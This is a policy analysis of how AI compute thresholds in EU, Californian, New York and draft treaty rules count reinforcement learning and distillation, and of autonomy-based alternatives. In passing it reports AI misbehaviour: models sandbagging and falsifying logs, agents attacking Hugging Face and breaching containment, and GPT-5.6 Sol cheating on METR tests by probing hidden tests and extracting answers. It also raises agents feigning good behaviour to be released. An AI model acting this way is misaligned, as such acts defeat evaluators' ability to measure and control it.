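The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider in its own right if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including 5 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning. A second company then adds 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning to make the model a better agent. That is 16 times the developer's reinforcement-learning compute, but only 27% of the compute used to train the original model. Because the addition is below the one-third threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP here, the second company wouldn't normally have to assess the new agent's systemic risks under the Act.

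The result changes if the second company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds this limit, so the second company becomes a provider with the full set of duties. Its obligations therefore depend partly on how much the first developer disclosed about its training.

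The Commission says it made the test relative to the original model because a fixed limit would be stricter for developers who modify large models, since training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. This reasoning suits fine-tuning on a set of examples. In reinforcement learning, compute also depends on how long the rollouts are and how many the developer discards, and neither is a good measure of how much the model changes.

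The Commission also argues that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the limit will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them in its own assessment, which is doubtful for reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny's training made a chat model broadly misaligned, and it probably took about a millionth of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP limit. An original provider could plan for someone training its model to act as an agent, but it can't know which tasks and graders that person will use.

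The rules also leave a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.15 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold, but the addition is only 28% of the original, so the second company doesn't become a provider under the one-third test. The first company's model is still below 10²⁵, so neither company has to notify the Commission. This can happen whenever the original model took between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

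For models without systemic risk, the Commission also defines training compute more narrowly, counting only compute that contributes directly to weight updates. Someone who modifies such a model could argue that generating rollouts doesn't count towards the one-third test, which would let them do more reinforcement learning before becoming a provider. The full cumulative count applies when deciding whether a model has systemic risk.

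The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a modifier below the threshold as a provider if the model had changed significantly. When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold and described the test as mainly forward-looking. Composer 2.5 would easily exceed the threshold, since Cursor's further training probably took more than five times as much compute as training the base model.

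### Distilled agents

Distillation lets a model benefit from reinforcement learning that doesn't appear in its own total. Suppose a company spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a large teacher model, with much of it going to reinforcement learning on long tasks. The teacher has 100 billion active parameters and writes 500 billion tokens of successful rollouts. The company then trains a smaller model, the size of DeepSeek-V3, on this text. The smaller model's total is as follows:

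- Pretraining: 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Writing the teacher's text: 2 × 100 billion × 500 billion = 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP
- Training on the text: 6 × 37 billion × 500 billion = 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP
- Total: 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The smaller model's total compute is about a third of the threshold, although the model may have acquired much of the teacher's skill at long tasks. Discarding nine tenths of the teacher's rollouts would raise the total to only 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the text were publicly accessible, the compute used to generate it would not count either, because the Commission thinks it may be impossible to tell such text from other public data.

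One teacher can supply many students, and counting its full training compute toward each would put tiny models over the threshold. Developers who use another company's model as a teacher may also not know how much compute went into it. But leaving out the teacher's training excludes the compute that contributed most to the student's ability to act as an agent, and Khalifa and Khan's experiments suggest that a student can also learn to cheat from its training examples. Giving reinforcement-learning compute more weight wouldn't help, since the student may have had no reinforcement learning of its own.

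### Whether the EU rules changed in 2026

The EU's main reform of the AI Act in 2026, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that it delayed rules for high-risk AI systems but did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

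The threshold seems to have stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

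The July 2025 guidelines also still appear to be in use. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates them 18 July 2026, which is probably a misprint for 2025 rather than a sign of a new version.

In a study for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, outside experts recommend reviewing the threshold regularly (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). They would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of tracking a fixed level of capability. By default, they would count all computation that directly contributes to weight updates in deployed models, and allow exclusions under clear criteria. Lennart Heim, who had earlier argued for counting only pretraining, co-wrote the study.

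Erben and colleagues also warn that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. The causes they list include synthetic data and self-play, in which a model learns by playing against itself and much of the compute goes to generating attempts. Their proposals do not represent the Commission's position.

The European Commission appointed a scientific panel in June 2026 to advise on enforcement. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control among the first areas of work the panel discussed on 23 November, but does not list a review of the compute threshold. The panel has also contributed to questions that the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment.

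Raising the threshold would make the counting rules matter to more leading developers. At 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining would be covered only if it also had more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning or other training that counts. The Commission would then need clearer rules on how to count compute from graders and rollouts, because those rules could determine which frontier models have systemic-risk duties.

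### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Reinforcement learning therefore counts under the text of the statute itself, whereas the EU addresses this only in a recital and guidelines. Like the EU, California gives all operations equal weight.

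The definition doesn't specify whether reinforcement-learning compute covers only the weight updates, or also the rollouts, or even the grader and its training. A model might use 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement-learning weight updates and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate rollouts, most of which are later discarded. Its total would be 9.5 × 10²⁵ without the rollouts, just below the threshold, and 1.15 × 10²⁶ with them, above it. Including the rollouts is the more natural reading, since reinforcement learning can't happen without them.

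California also explicitly counts integer operations, which matters for rollouts because developers can run models in integer arithmetic to generate text more cheaply. The EU's measure refers to floating-point operations, and the Commission's rule on precision addresses only these.

California has no equivalent of the one-third test. Its definition of a frontier developer appears to require that the developer itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10²⁶ threshold. A company that added a moderate amount of reinforcement learning to another firm's frontier model would probably not qualify, even if the training made the model far more autonomous. The strictest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update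 these definitions.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, as well as models distilled from them at a compute cost of over $5 million. A distilled agent could therefore be covered even if its own training used few operations, which the EU threshold does not allow for. The cost test also gives reinforcement learning somewhat more weight than an operation count would, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

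Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. The 2025 wording is therefore more useful as an example of how to draft a distillation rule than as a guide to developers' current duties.

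## Giving reinforcement-learning compute a heavier weight or its own threshold

Lawmakers who think equal counting underrates reinforcement learning could multiply its compute by a weight, set a separate limit for it, or require a new assessment after a set amount of further training. No named person or group appears to advocate a weight. A draft international agreement sets a separate, lower limit for post-training. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both tied assessments to the amount of further training. Repeat assessments fit the evidence best, because they don't require anyone to decide how much pretraining a FLOP of reinforcement learning is worth. But no rule based on compute alone would catch a small training run with faulty graders.

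### A weighted sum

A weighted count would replace the plain total with

weighted compute = pretraining FLOP + w × reinforcement-learning FLOP

The EU's present rule sets w at 1. Suppose a model has had 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining and 5 × 10²³ of reinforcement learning. Its plain total is 9.5 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. It crosses the threshold once w exceeds 2, because reinforcement learning then contributes more than the missing 10²⁴. For any model pretrained below the threshold, the weight has to satisfy

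w > (10²⁵ − pretraining FLOP) ÷ reinforcement-learning FLOP

| Model | Pretraining FLOP | Reinforcement-learning FLOP | w must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 2 |
| The same reinforcement learning on a smaller base | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero's training | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²² | About 500 to 1,100 |

R1-Zero shows how hard it is to choose a useful weight. Its training turned an ordinary base model into a reasoning model, the kind of change that equal counting seems to miss. But at a weight of 500, any model with 2 × 10²² FLOP of reinforcement learning would reach the threshold, however little pretraining it had. A model with 7 billion parameters would reach it after generating and training on about 360 billion tokens. The law would cover many small models that are far from the most advanced.

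A low weight, by contrast, has too little effect. Counting reinforcement-learning compute twice raises the total in the first example by about 5%, while the European Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. The weight would have to exceed 6.7 to change that total by more than the permitted error.

### What evidence could fix the weight

A weight is an exchange rate between two kinds of training:

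w = effect of one more reinforcement-learning FLOP ÷ effect of one more pretraining FLOP

The regulator first has to choose which effect to measure. Suppose researchers found that 5 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning lengthened a model's time horizon as much as another 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining would have. The weight for autonomy would then be 9, which would give the model in the first example a weighted total of 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

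The researchers might then measure how often the same model tampers with tests. If the graders used in training caught most shortcuts, reinforcement learning would have made tampering rarer, and the weight for misbehaviour would be negative. If the graders missed them, tampering would have become much more common. Extra pretraining might barely change the rate of tampering, so the formula would divide a large number by one close to zero. The weights for autonomy and misbehaviour differ because autonomy depends largely on the base model and the tasks, while misbehaviour depends largely on the graders.

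Training can even reduce one kind of misbehaviour in a model while increasing another. OpenAI's later training of o3 made it much less likely to falsify a log but more likely to underperform on purpose, so no single number describes both changes.

A weight based on information per FLOP would be far below 1. Ord estimates in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that, on the longest tasks models can now do, reinforcement learning provides about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. At w = 0.000001, reinforcement learning would add almost nothing to the compute count. Such a weight would be a poor measure of risk, since R1-Zero's training changed the model a great deal with very little information.

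Choosing which effect to measure would still not settle the weight, because the effect of a FLOP changes during a run. On the S-shaped curve from one set of Khatri and colleagues' mathematics runs, a FLOP at the curve's halfway point adds about 255 times as much ability as one added after ten times as much compute. A regulator could reduce this difference to a factor of five by averaging over the whole run, but the average would still depend on when the developer stops.

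The weight would also go out of date if reinforcement learning and pretraining became more efficient at different rates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If both kinds of training improved at that rate, the weight could stay the same and only the threshold would need to fall. If reinforcement learning became three times as efficient each year and pretraining only one and a half times, a weight that was correctly set at 2 would need to rise to 4 after one year and 8 after two.

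Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress. A similar advance in reinforcement learning would let a developer reach the same ability with about a seventh of the compute. Until someone changed the weight set in law, the developer's weighted total would be lower even though the risk was the same.

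### A lower limit for post-training

Scher and colleagues work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, sets three limits:

- Developers must report any training run above 10²² FLOP and get approval for it.
- The agreement prohibits post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP.
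- It prohibits all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

These limits are much stricter than the EU's rules. The EU lets a developer exceed 10²⁵ FLOP if it takes on extra duties, whereas the draft bans training at a tenth of that amount. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restates the same limits, as does *Article IV*, a version of the draft on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

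Scher and colleagues set the limit for post-training ten times lower than the limit in the other prohibition because of how capable existing models already are. They count between 50 and 100 models that had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open-weight models that people have downloaded. An agreement can't stop people from using such models, but it could stop them from making large improvements. The tenfold gap is therefore not meant as a weight of 10 for post-training, and the lower limit applies to supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning.

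The draft's wording covers more than this reason justifies. It defines post-training as any training run after a model's pretraining, and also counts all training of models older than the agreement. Read literally, the lower limit therefore applies to new models too, which could use only a tenth as much compute in a post-training run as in pretraining. The notes to the draft, however, describe the limit as meant for the older models.

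Scher and colleagues set the general limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because they don't expect models trained with today's methods to be dangerous below it and it leaves some room for better methods. They treat all the numbers as guesses. A technical body would update the limits, subject to a veto by the United States or China. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately for up to thirty days.

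The post-training limit is high compared with some influential training runs. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 6% to 13% of the limit, so a developer could repeat that training on an existing model with inspectors' approval, or perhaps without needing approval. But Cursor's further training of Composer 2.5 probably used more than 300 times the limit.

Enforcement would also be harder for post-training than for pretraining. The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. At that speed, they would reach the post-training limit in 73 days. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, and at 10% of peak speed, reaching the limit would take a year. Someone could therefore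 break the reporting rule by doing a substantial reinforcement-learning run on unmonitored chips.

A milder version, also an analytical option, could suit a law like the EU's. A model would fall under the systemic-risk duties if its reinforcement-learning compute exceeded a set amount, regardless of its total compute. This avoids the exchange rate, but a fixed limit treats small and frontier base models alike, even though the same training does more for a better base model. Lawmakers could exclude the smallest models by also setting a minimum amount of pretraining.

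### Repeat assessments

Anthropic and Google DeepMind first used compute to decide when to retest a model, rather than whether a law should cover it. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted in the critical post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, committed the company to evaluating a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

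Google DeepMind defined effective compute as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine compute, model size, data and algorithmic improvements. A new method that halves the compute needed for the same performance doubles effective compute, even if the developer uses no more chips. The company estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the usual practice of enlarging the model and its training data together, since multiplying both by 2.4 raises compute about sixfold.

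The interval between tests also determined how much safety margin they needed. Google DeepMind planned to set its early-warning tests so that a model would pass them while it was still at least six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a dangerous level of capability. Otherwise a model could reach that level between two rounds of testing.

Effective compute works less well for reinforcement learning. To convert a reinforcement-learning run into effective compute, a company needs a scaling law that relates the run to pretraining, and that law would contain a weight like w. Anthropic's October 2024 revision avoided the conversion. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the new rule called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, excluding post-training, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The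 post describes this rule as weaker than the original, partly because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due.

The companies' newer policies put more emphasis on reports and capability levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a central section on Risk Reports. Version 3.0 introduced these reports and called for one every three to six months, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. The article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes new "Tracked Capability Levels", which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. The *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* itself includes agency and tool use among the abilities to assess.

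A law could require repeat assessments without measuring effective compute, for example whenever a model's reinforcement-learning compute had grown fourfold since the last assessment. A model that went from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP would need about five assessments, and five more would take it to 10²⁷. Testing after every additional 10²³ FLOP would instead require 10 assessments by 10²⁴ and 100 by 10²⁵, but none below 10²³.

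The fourfold rule compares reinforcement-learning compute only with earlier reinforcement-learning compute, so it needs no exchange rate with other kinds of training compute. It also suits the smooth curves that Khatri and colleagues found, where the factor by which compute grows matters more than the amount added. In the EU, the European Commission expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess risk continuously, and suggests more thorough work at regular intervals and before important decisions. The rule could fit into this process by making a large increase in reinforcement-learning compute one of the occasions for the more thorough work.

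### Harmless large runs and dangerous small ones

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning to make a model excellent at the board game Go. Ord points out that Google DeepMind's earlier game-playing agents became far better than people at the games they trained on but transferred little of that skill to other games. Yet the Go run would add as much to a weighted sum as a run of the same size that trained the model to break into computers. With a weight of 3, either run would bring the model in the first example under the law.

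A ban on large post-training runs would also stop the Go training unless the ban made an exception for it. The MIRI draft lets its technical body make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. If the rule required a repeat assessment instead, the developer could carry on after one round of testing. Mistakes of this kind therefore do much less harm under an assessment requirement than under a ban.

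Small runs in badly designed environments are a greater problem. Jose and Stastny made a chat model broadly misaligned with reinforcement learning that probably took about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A run of that size would need a weight above 230,000 to bring a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining over the EU threshold. The run was also more than 2,000 times too small to fall under the MIRI draft's reporting rule. An assessment triggered by fourfold growth would probably miss it on any model that had already had much reinforcement learning.

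A calendar rule would eventually catch such a run, because it requires an assessment however little compute the developer used, but that might take three or six months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, while running mostly on a model that the company never meant to release. A deadline months away would come too late to prevent that kind of incident.

### Ways around the count

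Any weight above 1 rewards developers for calling reinforcement learning something else. Moving some of the compute into another category lowers the weighted total by

(w − 1) × compute moved

At a weight of 3, the model in the first example has a weighted total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ and falls under the law. If its developer reclassified 3 × 10²³ FLOP of the reinforcement learning as mid-training, the total would drop to 9.9 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. At a weight of 1, reclassifying would not change the total, which is a considerable advantage of equal counting.

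The developer might be able to avoid the heavier weight without mislabelling anything. It could let the model attempt each task 16 times, keep the successful attempts and fine-tune the model to imitate them. This is formally supervised learning, but it still makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A regulator could define reinforcement learning to include any training on outputs selected by a score, but then much ordinary training on filtered synthetic data would also get the heavier weight.

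The MIRI draft closes this loophole only for models older than the agreement, for which all further training counts as post-training, whatever the developer calls it. For new models, pretraining includes reinforcement learning done before any adaptation to particular tasks, so a developer could try to do its reinforcement learning early and use the higher limit. It could also split a large post-training run into several smaller ones, unless inspectors added them together. Inspectors would have some chance of noticing either tactic, because runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval and may use only training methods on an approved list.

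Developers could avoid a heavier weight on reinforcement-learning compute more completely through distillation, because the student model may have had no reinforcement learning of its own. The MIRI limit handles distillation better because it covers all post-training. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on 500 billion tokens of a teacher model's output would slightly exceed the limit, but training it on 450 billion would not, and the student might learn nearly as much.

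Inference compute is even harder to include in a count of training compute. A company can let a finished model write ten times as much text on each task, which may make it more capable without adding any training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that people already disagree about whether thresholds should include post-training and inference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, may be an early sign that better performance now depends less on large training runs. They warn that a method that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning could seriously undermine their agreement. A calendar-based assessment would at least let evaluators test the model with the amount of inference that people use in practice.

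### The case for leaving the count alone

Counting all compute equally is simple, and developers can estimate the total in advance. The European Commission expects a provider to make this estimate before starting the main pretraining run, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Developers can plan pretraining fairly precisely, but they may extend reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving.

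A weight would magnify the resulting error. If the developer in the first example planned 5 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning but used twice as much, the plain total would rise by about 5%. At a weight of 10, the weighted total would rise by 36%, from 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁵.

A weight would also affect fewer models than it might seem. If reinforcement learning makes up 5% of a model's compute, counting it twice changes the legal outcome only if the model's unweighted total is between 9.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. With a 50% share, the lower end of that range drops to 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

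Heim and Koessler treat compute as only a first filter, which supports keeping the count simple. Including some harmless models matters little if closer testing follows. The argument is weaker for dangerous models that the filter misses, because those may never be tested. The European Commission can partly correct such mistakes by designating a model below the threshold, but it first has to learn that the model is unusually capable.

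Sara Hooker criticises compute thresholds in general in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which Scher and colleagues cite on whether FLOP thresholds are appropriate. If compute is a poor guide to risk, adding a weight that nobody can measure reliably will not make it a good one. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer limits based on what a model can do, but they use compute because it is available and nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training. That reasoning justifies using compute to decide whether a training run may begin, but it is a weaker reason to keep relying on compute once there is a model to test.

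## Using measured autonomy or capability as the trigger

An autonomy trigger is a rule under which legal duties begin when tests show that a trained model has a stated degree of autonomy, however much compute it used. Regulators wouldn't have to decide how to weigh reinforcement-learning compute against pretraining compute, because the tests measure the combined effect of both. EU law already lets regulators consider autonomy, and several researchers have proposed stricter rules. But current tests can't reliably score the strongest models, so a law would still need to use compute to decide which models to test.

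### Banning long-term planning agents

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, quotes this as their main recommendation.

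A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. On the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024, Cohen named long-horizon reinforcement-learning agents as the central example.

The definition depends on how developers built a system rather than on its test scores. Cohen doesn't trust tests for this purpose. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, an evaluator must either give it a real chance to escape or trick it into believing it has one. Tricks might work for years, he says, and then fail with the first agent that sees through them, because that agent would behave well to get released.

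A legal ban also needs a capability threshold. Cohen would list dangerous capabilities and estimate the resources and training needed to produce them. He accepts FLOP as a crude proxy but has not settled on a number, suggesting only a power of ten with an exponent in the twenties or perhaps the thirties. Above that level, developers could still train systems that purely imitate people, but not agents optimised for long-term goals. Two models trained with the same compute could therefore be treated differently, with one allowed and the other banned because of how it was trained. This would separate them much more sharply than any weighting of reinforcement-learning FLOP.

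The definition is hard to apply because current models mix imitation with reinforcement learning. Cohen called the language models of 2024 technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitating human text. That was a fair description of DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took 0.2% of its GPU-hours. It is less clearly true of Cursor's Composer 2.5. The definition also doesn't specify how much reinforcement learning, or how long a task, turns a language model into a long-term planning agent. Distilled agents are hard to classify too, because they learn by imitating a trained agent instead of a person.

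Cohen expects any workable definition to cover some harmless systems. He would relax the ban once researchers can tell which agents would not escape if given the chance.

### Limiting what an agent may do alone

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes limiting how many consecutive actions an agent can take without human intervention. He argues that training compute doesn't reflect abilities that come from reasoning at the time of use, and that actions are easier to observe than inference compute, which is hard to count because agents store and reuse results and work in parallel.

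Regulators would raise the limit gradually, allowing sequences of T actions once they have enough evidence that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk. A developer would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. At the limit, the agent would have to stop or continue under close human supervision.

Evidence of this kind is weak protection against rare disasters. If a million runs pass without harm, the usual statistical bound still allows a true rate of up to three harmful runs per million, or 300 in the next hundred million. Counting actions is also not straightforward, because an agent could write a script that carries out 1,000 operations and run it as a single action. Osogami leaves the definition open and suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software.

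A group of agents can also exceed a limit on actions even if each agent stays within it. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack had stopped after 100 actions, together they could still have taken about 70,000. Osogami would therefore count the linked actions of cooperating agents together, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate without anyone having planned it, as the Hugging Face agents did even though they were supposed to work in isolation.

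### Liability for systems that combine three properties

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, uses compute and autonomy for different purposes. Developers would report any model that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training and operation, or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Governments would prohibit exceeding 10²⁷ FLOP in total or 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

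Below those caps, the strictest rules would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. Their developers and operators would face strict liability, meaning they pay for harm even if they took reasonable care, and any one of them could owe the full amount. In some cases, individuals could face criminal charges. A developer could return to ordinary liability, which depends on fault, by showing that its system lacks one of the three properties or has strong enough safety guarantees. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and a capable general system that only answers questions isn't autonomous.

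Aguirre would later add tiered licences based on capability. The lowest tier would require only notification, and the highest would require numerical guarantees of safety and control before development begins.

The limits on speed would do little about agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. If 1,200 agents each write 100 tokens per second on a model with 100 billion active parameters, they use about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, roughly a fortieth of the reporting level. The liability rules would therefore have to cover such agents, but those rules include no test for "high" autonomy. A developer could also claim the exemption for a question-answering system, and someone else could then use a harness and a little more reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent. The exemption would be safer if the developer had to show that this conversion is difficult.

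### Autonomy in the EU rules and company policies

The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission use measured autonomy as a ground for regulating a model below the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can designate such a model, which then carries the same duties as one above the threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision, which include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, as well as its size and number of users. But the annex doesn't define autonomy or set a level at which it becomes decisive, and the Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model on this ground.

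The EU's Code of Practice considers autonomy at a later stage, when providers of the most advanced models have to assess loss of control as a systemic risk. It asks them to consider their models' propensities as well as their abilities. Providers largely set their own risk levels, so the Code has no common autonomy threshold. The Commission's AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment, but it has not published a decision based on a measured degree of autonomy.

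Companies also set their own thresholds, mostly for a model's ability to automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. METR concluded in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached this level and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon but did not consider the result robust. It instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

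METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a horizon can inform such a decision without settling it. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, both for automating AI research and for "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside its developer's control. It also considered whether the model's design or training incentives had changed in ways that mattered for risk. A law based only on the horizon would leave out that last question, the one most directly about reinforcement learning.

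### A shared limit on prediction error

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on a limit based on log-perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross it until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, for instance through a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and would then agree on the next limit. He also wants shared standards for testing these models and for challenging the safety arguments made for them, ready by the time anyone first uses the models.

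He gives no number for the limit. In OpenAI's essay, he expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. With natural logarithms, going from 0.76 to that range raises the typical probability of the correct token from 47% to about 50%. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, points out that the proposal doesn't specify what the safety milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

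Pachocki worries most that AI will speed up research on pretraining itself. He writes that simple ideas in deep learning have gone unnoticed for years and that models might find many of them as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help alignment research too, but not fast enough to keep up.

Unlike a FLOP limit, a limit on log-perplexity would account for such discoveries. If a new method reached the same log-perplexity with a third of the compute, a model trained with it would count a third as much toward a FLOP limit but just as much toward a log-perplexity limit. Log-perplexity also has practical advantages over a time horizon, since developers can measure it during pretraining and nobody has to decide whether the model cheated.

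Comparing companies is harder, as Pachocki acknowledges, because they use different training data and test texts. OpenAI's test text is its own code, and the Free Press Journal notes his concession that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models. Because companies also use different tokenizers, a shared limit would probably have to use bits per byte:

bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

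At 4 bytes per token, a log-perplexity of 0.70 equals 0.25 bits per byte. Without this conversion to bytes, a developer could appear to be safely short of the limit just by switching to longer tokens. Unlike with most benchmarks, companies would benefit from a bad score. A developer might also keep code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage that the limit doesn't cover.

Mowshowitz thinks one company's figures would be useful even before they can be compared with another company's, because they would show how fast its models are improving. He urges Anthropic to publish its own. He notes that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations but hasn't named a specific alternative, and that securities law may make it hard for it to publish the figures until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends.

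Pachocki also says that log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that successive limits are hard to space because nobody knows the lowest possible score.

Pachocki's most important concession for judging reinforcement learning is that log-perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining. A limit based on the base model's score therefore gives reinforcement-learning compute no weight. According to Microsoft, the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol is in the same range as MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819, so GPT-5.6 Sol would be well short of a limit that applies when the score falls to 0.70. Yet agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack, and the model cheated heavily in METR's tests. To cover this kind of risk, the limit would need a test of the finished model, and Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" could include one.

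### Three horizons for one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a measured time horizon can depend on a scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

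| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a law imposed duties at a threshold of 24 hours, they would not apply to the model under METR's standard method but would apply under either alternative. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives such a wide range because it removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

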